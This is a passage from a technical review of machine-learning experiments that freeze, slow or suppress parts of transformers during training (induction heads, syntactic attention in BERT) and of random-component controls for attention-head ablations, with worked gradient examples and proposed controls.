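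A retrieval test gave a less expected result. After further training on sequences with eight key-value pairs, the model with a quarter of its heads fixed found the right value among 64 pairs 54 per cent of the time, compared with 26 to 29 per cent for the ordinary model and two pruned ones. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the fixed heads remain useful for retrieval. It could also mean that the other heads specialised more strongly in retrieval because the fixed ones couldn't. Removing the fixed heads from the finished model would help decide between these explanations.

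### Choosing and aligning donors

A researcher can combine every donor with every recipient to find out whether a donor is good in general or only fits one recipient. With seeds 5, 6 and 7 in both roles, this gives three same-seed pairs and six cross-seed pairs. If the first layer from seed 5 is just easier to read, it should speed up learning in all three recipients. If the match matters, each recipient should learn fastest with the donor that shares its seed. A standard run of the small induction network takes seven minutes, so the three donor runs and nine frozen runs would take less than an hour and a half. More seeds would be better, because three same-seed pairs give little information about how much the benefit varies.

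Sharing a seed also means sharing the initial weights of every layer. Testing a donor that starts with the recipient's second-layer weights but different first-layer weights would show which layer's initial weights matter. If the first layer adapts to the second layer's initial weights during training, this donor should help about as much as one with the same seed.

Aligning a cross-seed donor is harder because the untrained recipient has no learned directions to align with. Research on lottery tickets suggests a solution. A ticket's mask, the list of weights to keep, normally works badly in a network with a different seed. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, first trained both networks in full and matched their neurons by how similarly they responded to the same images. They then reordered the mask to fit this matching and retrained the second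 network with it from an early checkpoint. The reordered mask gave better accuracy than the original mask at every network width they tried, and the advantage grew as they removed more weights. But when training restarted from the random initial weights, neither the reordered mask nor the original ticket in its own network worked well.

To test whether mismatched directions explain why a donor layer from a different seed helps less than one from the same seed, a researcher can first train the recipient normally and fit a rotation that maps the donor's first-layer outputs onto the recipient's. The researcher then restarts the recipient's training with the donor's layer frozen and the rotation applied to its output. If the different-seed donor now helps as much as the same-seed one, mismatched directions explain the original gap. If it helps only a little, the cause remains unclear, because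 the rotation may have aligned the layers imperfectly.

The reverse test avoids that uncertainty by using the same-seed donor and applying a random rotation to what the second layer reads from it. The frozen layer still supplies exactly the same information, so any slowdown must come from the change in the directions that encode it. If the network's normalisation subtracts each vector's mean, as in Singh and colleagues' network, the rotation has to leave that mean unchanged. Otherwise the normalisation would remove different information in the two runs.

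## Slowing one attention pattern tenfold

Freezing a layer stops its learning completely, whichever weights it is frozen at. A milder intervention slows the learning of one part of the network without changing the network's predictions. Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the first step of an induction circuit, in a transformer that can also solve its task by memorising. If the two solutions compete, slowing the induction circuit should make the transformer end up memorising more often.

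### Two ways to predict the next state

Each training sequence contains up to 256 states, and each state is one of ten. A Markov chain generates the sequence, so the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and fit into a ten-by-ten table. Gibson and colleagues draw K random tables before training, where K is the task diversity, and every training sequence follows one of them.

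The network can predict the next state in two main ways:

- Generalising: it counts which states have followed the current state earlier in the sequence. An induction head does this, and it works for any chain.
- Memorising: it stores the K tables in its weights, infers from the sequence which chain is running, and looks up the probabilities. This works only for chains in the training set.

Early memorisation identifies the chain from how often each state occurs, so it doesn't need attention to the previous state. A later, more accurate form uses pairs of neighbouring states, so it does need that attention.

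The network abruptly forms an induction head if the diversity, K, is above a critical value, K1\*, and otherwise memorises without ever forming one. Gibson and colleagues count the head as formed if, at any point in 10,000 training steps, more than 0.45 of the second layer's attention goes to states that followed earlier copies of the current state. Using a binary search over K, they found that K1\* is about 94. Of 64 networks trained with K = 94 from different seeds, some formed the head early and the rest still lacked it after 50,000 steps.

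Gibson and colleagues argue that K1\* comes from a race between memorisation and the induction head, rather than from the network running out of room to store too many chains. Memorising takes longer as K grows, while the induction head takes about the same time to form at any K. Whichever circuit lowers the loss first removes much of the error that would have trained the other.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had already analysed such a race in a simpler model, where a feed-forward part memorises labels while an attention head learns to copy them from the context. The head learns at a rate proportional to the average probability that the memorising part still gives to the wrong label. If that probability reaches zero first, the head never forms.

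### How the slowing works

Let A′ be a first-layer attention weight on the previous state. Gibson and colleagues replace it with

A = w · A′ + (1 − w) · stop(A′)

where w = 1/10 and stop is the stop-gradient. As with a scaled layer output, the predictions stay the same and only a tenth of the gradient passes back. The first layer's value matrix still learns at its usual speed. With this change, K1\* roughly doubled, measured over four seeds.

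That is good evidence against a pure capacity limit, because the network could still store as many chains as before. But the tenfold reduction applies to the gradient through one set of attention weights, and the whole circuit may have slowed much less. In Gibson and colleagues' own theory, the second layer's matching grows faster than previous-state attention and mostly determines when the induction head forms.

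The softmax, which makes the attention weights add up to one, also complicates the dose. Let g be the gradient of the loss for the attention weight on the previous state, and ḡ the weighted average of the same quantity over all other positions. The gradient for the previous state's attention score is then

A · (1 − A) · (g − ḡ)

and the intervention changes the last factor to w · g − ḡ. With A = 0.1, g = −1 and ḡ = 0, the gradient goes from −0.09 to −0.009, a tenfold slowing. With g = −3 and ḡ = −2, the ordinary gradient is again −0.09, but the altered one is +0.153, so training would push attention away from the previous state. This can happen if every position carries some shared useful information. It can't have dominated in Gibson and colleagues' runs with many chains, since the induction head still formed there, only later. Replacing g with ḡ + w · (g − ḡ) in the backward pass would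 slow the preference for the previous state by exactly ten in both cases.

### Which optimiser?

Gibson and colleagues' standard recipe uses AdamW, and a separate check of the intervention uses plain SGD. They don't name the optimiser for the K1\* comparison, although their public code should show which one they used. SGD would preserve the scaling, whereas AdamW could undo part of it, as it does when a whole layer's gradients shrink. Their appendix reports a related cancellation, in which a theoretically predicted effect of sequence length on the induction head's formation time appeared under SGD but largely vanished under AdamW.

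The cancellation would be incomplete here, because the query and key matrices also receive gradients through attention to other positions. Suppose that a weight gets a steady gradient of size 1 through previous-state attention and random gradients of typical size q through the rest. Under Adam, the weight's speed is then about

w / √(w² + q²)

Setting w to 0.1 slows the weight about sevenfold when q = 1, but the weight keeps 71 per cent of its speed when q = 0.1. If the runs used AdamW, K1\* may have doubled in response to fairly weak slowing. The direction of the result would still hold, but the factor of ten would not measure the amount of slowing.

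Gibson and colleagues trained the slowed networks ten times as long, so that a head that formed late would still count. Without this extension, K1\* could have risen just because the slower heads had not formed by the end of training. Giving the ordinary networks the same extra time would make the comparison even, though the 50,000-step runs at K = 94 suggest that it would change little.

### Speeding up memorisation

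The race explanation also predicts that faster memorisation will raise K1\*. To test this, Gibson and colleagues gave the network the identity of the chain that generated each sequence. They assigned each chain a trainable vector and added it to the input of the second feed-forward layer. K1\* rose about tenfold.

This result is harder to interpret than the slowing result. A network that is given the chain doesn't have to infer it, so memorisation becomes more accurate as well as faster, especially at the start of a sequence. The same shift would be expected if the network ended up with whichever solution had the lower final loss. Raising the learning rate of the second feed-forward layer, which memorisation relies on, would speed up memorisation without adding information.

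Gibson and colleagues also checked whether each intervention affected only its intended circuit, testing at small K, where the network memorises, and at large K, where it generalises.

| Intervention | Memorising at small K | Generalising at large K |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through previous-state attention cut to a tenth | Unaffected | Later |
| Chain identity supplied | Faster | Unaffected |

A general slowdown would have delayed both circuits, so this result strongly supports the race under SGD. If the K1\* runs used AdamW, the check needs repeating with AdamW. The check also covers only the early form of memorisation. The later form also uses previous-state attention, so the intervention presumably slows it too. That probably doesn't explain the higher K1\*, because slower memorisation would leave more error for the induction head to reduce.

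### From one dose to a series

Both interventions raise K1\*, but so would almost anything that makes induction heads harder to learn. A dose-response control varies the intervention's strength and compares the results with a relation the researcher wrote down beforehand.

The race supplies such a relation. Suppose that memorisation time grows as K to the power ν, and that a given w makes the induction head form D times as late. The two circuits then tie at

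K1\*(w) = K1\*(1) · D^(1/ν)

Outside the race, the researcher can measure D by using a fresh chain for every sequence, which makes memorising impossible, and ν by using few chains. This leaves nothing to adjust when the K1\* runs begin. The table uses invented delays and ν = 1.5.

| w | Delay D | K1\* if the circuits race | K1\* if capacity sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 67 | 94 |
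| 1 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 134 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 196 | 94 |
| 0.03 | 5 | 275 | 94 |

By the same formula, if the induction head formed ten times as late, a doubling of K1\* would imply that memorisation time grows as K to the power 3.3. If memorisation time is instead proportional to K, the head formed only twice as late. Gibson and colleagues tested only one dose, so their result is consistent with both possibilities.

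The row with w = 3 is the most demanding test because K1\* has to fall there. Gibson and colleagues limit w to values between 0 and 1, but their construction also works above 1. At w = 3, the expression 3 · A′ − 2 · stop(A′) still equals A′ and triples the gradient.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list and multiplied its attention at the correct positions by a constant c. Setting c to 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau in the loss, while setting it to 10 shortened it. Testing values both below and above the normal value of 1 gives better evidence than testing a single value that attention affects the plateau's length. However, c changes both the forward pass and the gradient, so raising it strengthens the signal to later layers as well as the gradient that trains attention. Using c · A − (c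 − 1) · stop(A), where stop blocks the gradient, would change only the gradient, and A + (c − 1) · stop(A) would strengthen the signal without directly multiplying the gradient for attention.

### Thresholds and reversals

A sudden jump in a series may come from the training recipe. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) varied the coupling strength in a modified attention layer. At a strength of 0.80 the network learned induction after 717 steps on average, but at 1.00 it learned nothing in 3,000 steps, and its loss fell only from 9.04 to 9.01. This failure depended on the learning rate as well as the coupling strength. With the learning rate scaled down, two of three networks at 1.00 learned the task, with accuracies of 96.2 and 94.4 per cent. Raising the rate gradually to its usual value didn't help. The paper concludes that coupling strength and step size can't be varied independently, and that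 its other failures at high strength hold for only one learning rate.

A fixed training length can also create an apparent threshold. If an induction head normally forms at step 2,000 and an intervention delays it sixfold, to step 12,000, a 10,000-step run ends before the head forms at any K, and K1\* appears to jump to infinity.

Reversals can be more informative. When Singh and colleagues varied the strength of their attention clamp, the network built a different circuit at the wrong-label end of the range. Comparing one clamped run with one ordinary run would not have revealed this. A series should therefore include enough doses to show a reversal, and the researcher should inspect the circuit at each end of the range.

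### Why a steady trend is not enough

Suppose an intervention slows the whole network by a factor of 1/w. The induction head then takes about 3 times as long to form at w = 0.3, 10 times as long at 0.1 and 33 times as long at 0.03. These formation times fall exactly on a straight line when plotted against 1/w, even though the intervention is not specific to induction.

K1\* is a better outcome measure than formation time because it depends on the relative speed of two circuits. If everything slows equally and the runs are long enough, the same circuit still finishes first and K1\* stays at 94. But slowing all attention learning would also raise K1\* steadily, because early memorisation depends less on learned attention patterns. A rising curve therefore supports the race explanation but doesn't show that previous-state attention has a special role.

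Repeating the specificity check at every dose would show whether memorisation also slows. A second series could lower the learning rate of all the attention matrices, or slow the second layer's matching, until the head forms as late as in the first series. If only the race matters, equal delays should give equal values of K1\*, whichever part was slowed. A difference would suggest a more specific effect, and slowing a matched random component would help to identify it.

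### Training one layer before the other

Staged training is an extreme form of differential training in which one part learns while the other is held fixed. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, compared several training orders in transformers with one attention layer and a linear output layer. In their main task, the network decides whether a word contains a target symbol, which it must learn from labelled examples. The "either" and "both" tasks have two targets. "Same ends" asks whether the first and last symbols of a string match. "Recall" is an induction task in which a fixed first layer supplies the previous-token step. The table gives average test accuracy over 50 seeds.

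| Training order | One target | Either | Both | Same ends | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Attention only | 50% | 50% | 94% | 51% | 2% |
| Output only | 86% | 85% | 75% | 50% | 16% |
| Attention, then output | 76% | 75% | 91% | 50% | 26% |
| Output, then attention | 100% | 78% | 87% | 50% | 100% |
| Output, attention, output | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

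In a sixth task, the model predicts a number from one relevant position. Only joint training and the three-stage order reached a test loss of 0.01, while the other orders ended between 0.28 and 0.50.

The gradient shows why attention fails when it goes first. Let γ be the share of attention on each symbol in a word, β the symbol's output weight, f the prediction and y the correct answer. The push to attend more to symbol i is

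(y − f) · γᵢ · Σⱼ (βᵢ − βⱼ) · γⱼ

If all output weights are equal, the differences between them are zero, so attention doesn't move. Suppose instead that one output step has given the target a weight of 0.4 and another symbol 0.2. For a word containing each once, with equal attention, f is −0.7 (the model subtracts 1 from its output) and y is 1. The push towards the target is then 1.7 · 0.5 · 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.085. Random output weights do move attention, but towards whichever symbols they happen to favour.

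Attention was essential in the recall task, although the attention-first results alone might suggest that it contributes little, since output training alone did better on the one-target task. In the recall task, output training alone reached 16 per cent accuracy, and a single attention step after one output step brought it to 100 per cent. Attention had nothing useful to learn from until the output layer had changed. Gopalani and Hu found similar evidence in their network, where the plateau disappeared when they froze the embeddings and attention at their final values from an earlier run.

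They also found that the plateau remained when the feed-forward layer or the embeddings were already trained. That seems to conflict with the idea that attention can't learn until the later layers have. But attention's value and output matrices were untrained in those runs, so the trained feed-forward layer may have read from the wrong directions, as can happen with a layer taken from another network.

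Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that one attention step followed by output training fails on the one-target task for at least one target symbol, whatever the step size. The proof assumes a single head that starts with uniform attention. Attention-first training reached 91 per cent on the "both" task, which suggests that this assumption matters. The network used for that task had four heads with random output weights, some of which may have favoured a target from the start. But the attention stage also lasted 1,250 steps instead of one, so the extra heads may not fully explain the result.

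The dependence on order also affects slowing experiments. In the one-target network, slowing only the output layer would delay attention too, because attention learns from differences between the output weights. A researcher who tracked only the attention pattern could easily conclude that the intervention had slowed attention directly.

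## Suppressing syntactic attention and then releasing it

Gibson and colleagues slowed one attention pattern throughout training. A researcher can also suppress a pattern for a while and then let the network learn it. The pattern may recover fully, form late or never form, and each outcome has several possible causes. Chen and colleagues first posted an early experiment of this kind in 2023. They used BERT, a language model that learns to fill in masked words from the text on both sides.

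### Penalising attention between linked words

Some of BERT's heads learn to attend between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues compute a parse score by finding the best head for each type of link and counting how often its strongest attention falls on the right word. In ordinary training this score jumps during a steep fall in the loss that lasts 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards the model improves on BLiMP, a grammar test of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair, such as "These patients do respect themselves" rather than "These patients do respect himself", and guessing scores 0.5.

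The order of events suggests that syntactic attention leads to grammatical ability. But across 25 published BERT models trained from different seeds, the parse score did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training by adding a penalty to the loss:

L = prediction loss + λ · Σ (max α(i→j) + max α(j→i))

The sum runs over all pairs of words i and j that an automatic parser links. α(i→j) is the attention from i to j, and each maximum is over all heads in all layers. Setting λ to 0.001 suppresses syntactic attention, a negative λ promotes it, and setting λ to 0 releases it. The table gives averages over three seeds.

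| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, and that suppressing it briefly improves the model.

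The second conclusion rests on a loss only 0.02 lower in the briefly suppressed models than in the ordinary ones at 100,000 steps, with a standard error of 0.01 for each average. Chen and colleagues had also tried several release times and picked 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at that checkpoint. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the benefit. By 300,000 steps the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Training new seeds with only the chosen release time would give a fairer estimate of the early gain.

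### Does grammar depend on syntactic attention?

Suppression damaged grammar far more than the loss alone would predict, which is good evidence that the penalty didn't lower grammar scores just by making BERT a worse model overall. In the table, the suppressed models had almost the same loss after 300,000 steps as the ordinary models had after 100,000 (1.76 against 1.77), but their BLiMP accuracy was 0.62 instead of 0.74. They did about as well as the ordinary models on GLUE, a set of general language tasks, with 0.73 against 0.74.

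Promoting syntactic attention raised the loss even more than suppressing it did, but left BLiMP accuracy intact. This helps answer another objection, that any extra gradient acting on attention would disrupt grammar.

Neither comparison shows that the suppressed attention matters because it is syntactic. Syntactically linked words are usually close together, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues found that the suppressed models did attend less to nearby words, and that they improved at predicting masked words from long stretches of text before they improved at predicting them from short ones. Chen and colleagues interpret this as an alternative strategy based on distant context. But a general shortage of local attention could also explain the poor grammar, since many grammatical rules concern words a few positions apart. Promoting syntactic attention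 can't separate these explanations, because it also encourages local attention.

Chen and colleagues reply that their penalty is narrowly targeted, so the cause should be syntactic attention or something closely associated with it. They add that grammatical ability always appeared after syntactic attention, even when they shifted the timing of syntactic attention. However, the order would be the same if both depended on local attention and the penalty delayed local attention. To test this, a researcher could penalise attention between unlinked words that are as far apart as the linked ones, and adjust λ until the loss rises as much as it does under the syntactic penalty. Chen and colleagues did not train a model with a comparable non-syntactic penalty.

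Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, came close to doing so. They applied a similar syntactic penalty to two-layer GPT-2 models, which predict the next word, and BLiMP accuracy was lower at λ = 0.01 than at λ = 0.001. They also trained models with a penalty on the copying attention of induction heads. But they report BLiMP accuracy only for the syntactic penalty, and how much the models benefit from earlier text only for the copying penalty. Running BLiMP on the copying-penalised models would show whether penalising a different kind of attention also harms grammar. The two penalties would still not be perfectly matched, because they computed the copying penalty on random repeated sequences instead of real text.

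Chen and colleagues' penalty may be substantial relative to the prediction loss. A text of 512 tokens has perhaps 400 words, nearly all of them linked to another word. If the strongest attention averages 0.5 in each direction and the code sums over the text as the formula does, the penalty is 0.001 · 400 · 1 = 0.4, a fifth of the suppressed models' prediction loss.

The penalty counts only the strongest head for each link. If ten heads each give a linked word a tenth of their attention, they add 0.1 to the penalty rather than 1. The network could therefore keep some syntactic information by spreading it across heads, which would also lower the parse score. This might partly explain why even the suppressed models score well above 0.5 on BLiMP.

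The safest claim is that concentrated attention between syntactically linked words, or the local attention that comes with it, helps BERT learn grammar. Calling it "necessary" is too strong, because the suppressed models still have some grammatical ability.

### Early, late and badly timed release

Chen and colleagues also varied how long they suppressed syntactic attention before setting λ to 0. After brief suppression, syntactic attention emerged earlier than in ordinary training and its parse score jumped higher. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump, and still longer suppression left no clear jump. In the models suppressed throughout, the loss began to fall at around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues take to be the onset of the alternative strategy. Releasing the attention during this onset, rather than earlier or later, gave the worst models.

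They infer that the network can't first adopt the alternative strategy and then develop syntactic attention in the usual way. They also suggest that the onset ends a critical period, a stage early in training when a temporary disturbance can cause permanent damage. But they note in one appendix that the suppressed behaviour appears as soon as the network is allowed to learn it, which is not what happens after a critical period. In another, they conclude that the critical period does not persist in longer training.

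The learning rate complicates the timing results because it rises over the first 10,000 steps. Release at step 3,000 happens at 30 per cent of the peak rate, and release at step 6,000 at 60 per cent. When the rates are summed, the first 3,000 steps are equivalent to about 450 steps at the peak rate, and the first 6,000 to about 1,800. Suppressing attention for twice as many steps therefore gives the network about four times as much training under the penalty.

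The bad results at step 6,000 could come from changing the loss during a phase change, as Chen and colleagues believe, or from changing it while the learning rate is still rising. A shorter warm-up might separate these explanations. If the alternative strategy then emerged after the warm-up ended, and releasing the suppression during its onset still gave the worst models, the rising learning rate could not be the cause.

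Another control is to lower λ gradually. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks have less trouble learning new tasks when the tasks change gradually. If lowering λ over several thousand steps prevented the damage, the cause would be the abrupt change rather than when syntactic attention becomes available.

### Old averages in the optimiser

When a researcher releases a component, Adam's running averages may still reflect gradients from before the release. *SingularClip* (2026) lists such outdated averages among the reasons networks can lose their ability to learn new tasks.

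*Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu, 2026) measured this effect in small networks that compress two noisy signals and reconstruct both. One network always received the first signal with less noise, and the other network's loss gave more weight to errors on that signal. The two networks reached nearly the same accuracy as each other on each signal. Takahashi and colleagues then gave both networks the same ten updates favouring the second signal, and measured how far their relative accuracy shifted on a scale from −1 to 1.

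| Adam's averages at the start of the new training | How much further the first network shifted |
|---|---|
| Each network's own | 0.195 |
| Reset in both | 0.010 |
| Squared-gradient averages swapped, in other seeds | −0.127 |

Swapping the averages of the gradients themselves hardly changed the result. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) found that out-of-date gradient averages harmed a language model far more than out-of-date squared-gradient averages did. The two results are compatible, because that experiment repeatedly skipped updates to the averages throughout training, whereas the gradient average recovers quickly from a single swap.

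In Takahashi and colleagues' networks, the difference between the two histories had almost vanished after 500 updates. Outdated averages therefore explain a delay just after release better than they explain a permanent loss. They could still have a lasting effect if the network could develop either of two strategies at that point and a brief disturbance determines which one it learns.

One control is to compare a release that keeps the optimiser's averages with one that resets them. Resetting also disturbs the weights, because Adam's first update after a reset moves almost every weight by about the full learning rate. A gentler third run keeps the averages but sets the learning rate to 0 for the first few thousand steps after release, while processing data under the new loss. This lets the averages adjust without changing the weights, provided the code multiplies the whole update by the learning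 rate. If recovery is equally slow in all three runs, old averages are probably not the cause.

### A lower learning rate at release

Most training lowers the learning rate over time, so a component released late may learn slowly just because every component does by then. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, shows how much this can matter. In a well-known earlier experiment, an image classifier first trained on blurred images never fully caught up, even after many epochs (passes through the data) on sharp ones. Pawlak reproduced this with heavily pixelated images, followed by 160 epochs of clean ones.

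The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3 per cent per epoch. After 140 epochs of degraded images, the network therefore started learning from clean images at a rate of only about 0.0014. Returning the rate to 0.1 at the switch nearly closed the gap to a network trained only on clean images. Resetting it to 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs widened the gap, since the ordinary schedule would still have been at 0.054 or 0.030.

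Much of this apparent critical period was therefore caused by the learning-rate schedule. But the restart doesn't show that the low rate was the only problem, because a high rate also lets the rest of the network overwrite what it learned from the degraded images. Pawlak also found that restarts helped less when only some classes had been degraded. Errors stayed concentrated in those classes, so an overall accuracy score could easily obscure them.

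If a release experiment restarts the schedule, the researcher should restart it at the same step in the ordinary run, because a restart could improve that run too. The researcher should also test the restart separately from any optimiser reset. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) restarts the schedule and resets the optimiser whenever it adds layers to a growing language model, which is sensible for training but can't show which change helps. Four runs, one for each combination of the two changes, would show the effect of each.

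A decayed learning rate probably doesn't explain Chen and colleagues' results. Their schedule lowers the rate linearly over a million steps, so the rate would still be about 96 per cent of its peak even if they released the suppression at step 50,000.

### Time before and after release

A component released at step 50,000 of a 100,000-step run has had half as long to learn by the end as one that was free from the start. Chen and colleagues checked for this by also measuring each model exactly 50,000 steps after its release, and the overall pattern was the same. This is fairly strong evidence that a lack of remaining steps did not cause the failure after long suppression, because the models released later had more total training when they were measured.

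This result doesn't show that the loss is permanent. Syntactic attention might still form after 200,000 more steps, and Chen and colleagues analysed no checkpoints beyond 300,000 because some runs became numerically unstable. A researcher who wants to claim permanent loss should continue the released run for several times as long as the delay seen after shorter suppression, and report that the component had not recovered by then.

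Experiments that vary when suppression starts have the same problem. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) studies a model that learns to answer questions about videos without using the videos. It adds a penalty against this shortcut before, during or after the shortcut emerges, always for the same number of steps. The measure of the shortcut ended at 0.60 with the early penalty and stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 with the late one. Because the penalties lasted equally long, this difference can't be explained by the early penalty having more time to work.

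No single series of runs can keep every duration equal, because the time before suppression, the time under it and the time after release add up to the length of the run. If one changes, another or the total must change too. At least two series are needed, such as the two that Chen and colleagues provide, one with a fixed total and one with a fixed time after release.

### When other components have taken over

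Even with a constant learning rate, no optimiser averages and unlimited time, a released component may never recover, because another component has already done its work. Two copies of the two-weight network, side by side, are enough to show this:

f = a1 · b1 + a2 · b2

The target is 1 and all four weights start at 0.1. Write p1 and p2 for the two products. Under gradient flow,

dp1/dt = 2 · p1 · (1 − p1 − p2)

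and p2 follows the same equation with p1 and p2 exchanged. Both products grow by the same percentage at any moment, so their ratio never changes while both paths learn. In an ordinary run each ends at 0.5. If a researcher freezes the first path and releases it later, the second gets a head start that the first can't make up.

| Release of the first path | Second path's product at release | First path's final product |
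|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Time 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Time 1 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Time 2 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Time 3 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The final output is 1 in every run. The first path has lost none of its ability to learn, although it looks as if it had missed a critical period. Returning the second path to its initial weights at release would bring both paths back to 0.5. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) analyses critical-period effects in larger linear networks and also attributes them to competition, in that case between sources of input. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) describes the result as winner-take-all, with one half of the network compensating for defects in the other.

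Shen and colleagues found something similar in their small network of attention and recurrent layers. They froze the recurrent layers from a different step in each run, released them at step 501 in every run, and trained until step 1,500. When the freeze began before about step 125, the attention layers' contribution to retrieval rose further after the release. When it began later, retrieval shifted back to the recurrent layers. The researchers' explanation is that attention kept the role only when it had gained a large enough lead.

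This design rules out several alternative explanations, because all the runs had the same learning rate at release and the same number of steps left, and Shen and colleagues preserved the optimiser's averages and the order of the data. But an earlier freeze also lasted longer and began when the recurrent layers were less developed, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The retained averages might have contributed to the changes immediately after release, but they are unlikely to explain lasting differences, because only about 8 per cent of an old value remained in the squared-gradient average after 50 steps in these runs.

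Their larger experiment is better evidence of a lasting effect. They froze the recurrent layers for roughly the first eleventh of language-model training, then trained everything. They reset the optimiser and the schedule at that point in both the frozen and the ordinary runs, so differences in the optimiser's old running averages can't explain the results. At the end of training, the largest model with early freezing, which had a billion weights, scored 36.0 per cent on a set of long-text tasks, compared with 32.8 per cent for the ordinary model. The improvement in loss was much smaller, and shrank from 0.020 in the smallest model to 0.006 in the largest. They used only one seed per model, but the long-text score improved at all six sizes.

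Competition explains Chen and colleagues' results less completely. In the two-path network, the released path stops growing because no error remains. The suppressed BERT models still had a loss of 2.02 when ordinary ones had reached 1.77, so syntactic attention could presumably have reduced their loss further. Suppression may also have made syntactic attention harder to learn after release. Uniform attention over 512 tokens gives each token about 0.002. If the penalty pushes a head's attention to a linked word down to 0.0002, the gradient that passes through the softmax to restore it is initially only about a tenth as large as it would be under uniform attention. Adam would offset some of this reduction, but probably not all.

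A frozen component, by contrast, has the same weights at release as when the freeze began. At release, the researcher can therefore restore the whole network by resetting all the other components to their weights from the start of the freeze. Only the optimiser's averages, the learning rate and the remaining training time can then differ. If the component now develops normally, changes in the other components caused its earlier failure to develop. After suppression by a penalty, the same reset would combine altered heads with older versions of the other components, which may no longer fit together. Resetting only the suppressed heads has the same drawback. In either case, a failure to recover would be hard to interpret, but a full recovery would still be informative.

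## Comparing chosen components with random ones

Almost any interference with training can delay a circuit. If freezing one head delays an induction circuit by 4,000 steps, that is weak evidence that the head is especially important to the circuit, unless freezing other heads delays it less. Researchers can check this by repeating the experiment on randomly chosen components. They do this more often when they ablate trained networks than when they train new ones, so the best recent examples come from ablation.

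### Five chosen heads and a thousand random draws

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, removed each of the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a trained language model, one at a time. The model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang measured the damage from each removal as the drop in the log-probability of the correct word, in nats. The model got 99.5 per cent of the sequences right, so accuracy could have missed a large loss of confidence. Huang used 100 sequences to pick the five heads whose removal did the most damage, and another 100 to measure the damage again, so that the selection would not exaggerate the effect.

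Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model and another 1,000 that matched the chosen set's number of heads in each layer.

| Effect of removing a head, in nats | Five chosen heads | Random mean | Middle 90% of random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, heads from any layer | 0.412 | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Copying, heads from the same layers | 0.412 | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |
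| Copying minus arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.011 | −0.130 to 0.163 |

None of the random sets matched the chosen five heads in their effect on copying. The effect is real, since it held up on new sequences and removing random heads, even from the same layers, does much less damage. However, Huang removed heads one at a time and averaged the effects, so the result doesn't show how much the model depends on the whole set.

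The last row is a test of whether the heads matter for copying in particular. Huang measured the same heads' effect on simple addition and subtracted it from their effect on copying. About 77 of the 1,000 random sets had a difference at least as large as the chosen heads' 0.139. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, the chosen heads' difference fell to 0.056, and more than a quarter of the random sets matched or exceeded it. The chosen heads may be important for many tasks. By these figures, removing one of them raises the loss on arithmetic by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds of the increase on copying. Three of the five chosen heads are in the first layer, where an induction head can't form.

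Specificity is therefore unproven in GPT-2 small, but not ruled out. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the chosen heads' difference was 0.492, and no random set matched it. Arithmetic is also a poor comparison task, because GPT-2 small got none of the sums right. Its typical probability for the correct answer was about 0.06 per cent, so a loss of 0.27 nats hardly amounts to losing an ability. A second task that the model can do would be a better test.

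Random controls don't catch every mistake. The code that Huang started from zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together. None of the five heads it selected were selected by the corrected version. Random heads would have gone through the same faulty code, so the chosen heads could still have stood out from them.

### How much random draws vary

Many studies compare their chosen heads with a single random set. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, shows that this can mislead. Pythia 1B scored 4.05 per cent on a synthetic induction task. When Xu removed one random set of heads from the layers containing the model's induction heads, accuracy rose to 36.05 per cent. Removing eight other random sets gave accuracies from 0.65 to 28.30 per cent, averaging 8.02. Xu looked for a mechanism behind the rise to 36.05 per cent and found none. In OLMo 1B, however,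 all nine random sets gave between 0.75 and 1.95 per cent, against a baseline of 1.00.

Xu recommends at least five random draws if the first has a large or unexpected effect, and otherwise considers one enough. This seems too lenient, because a draw close to the baseline can also come from a wide distribution.

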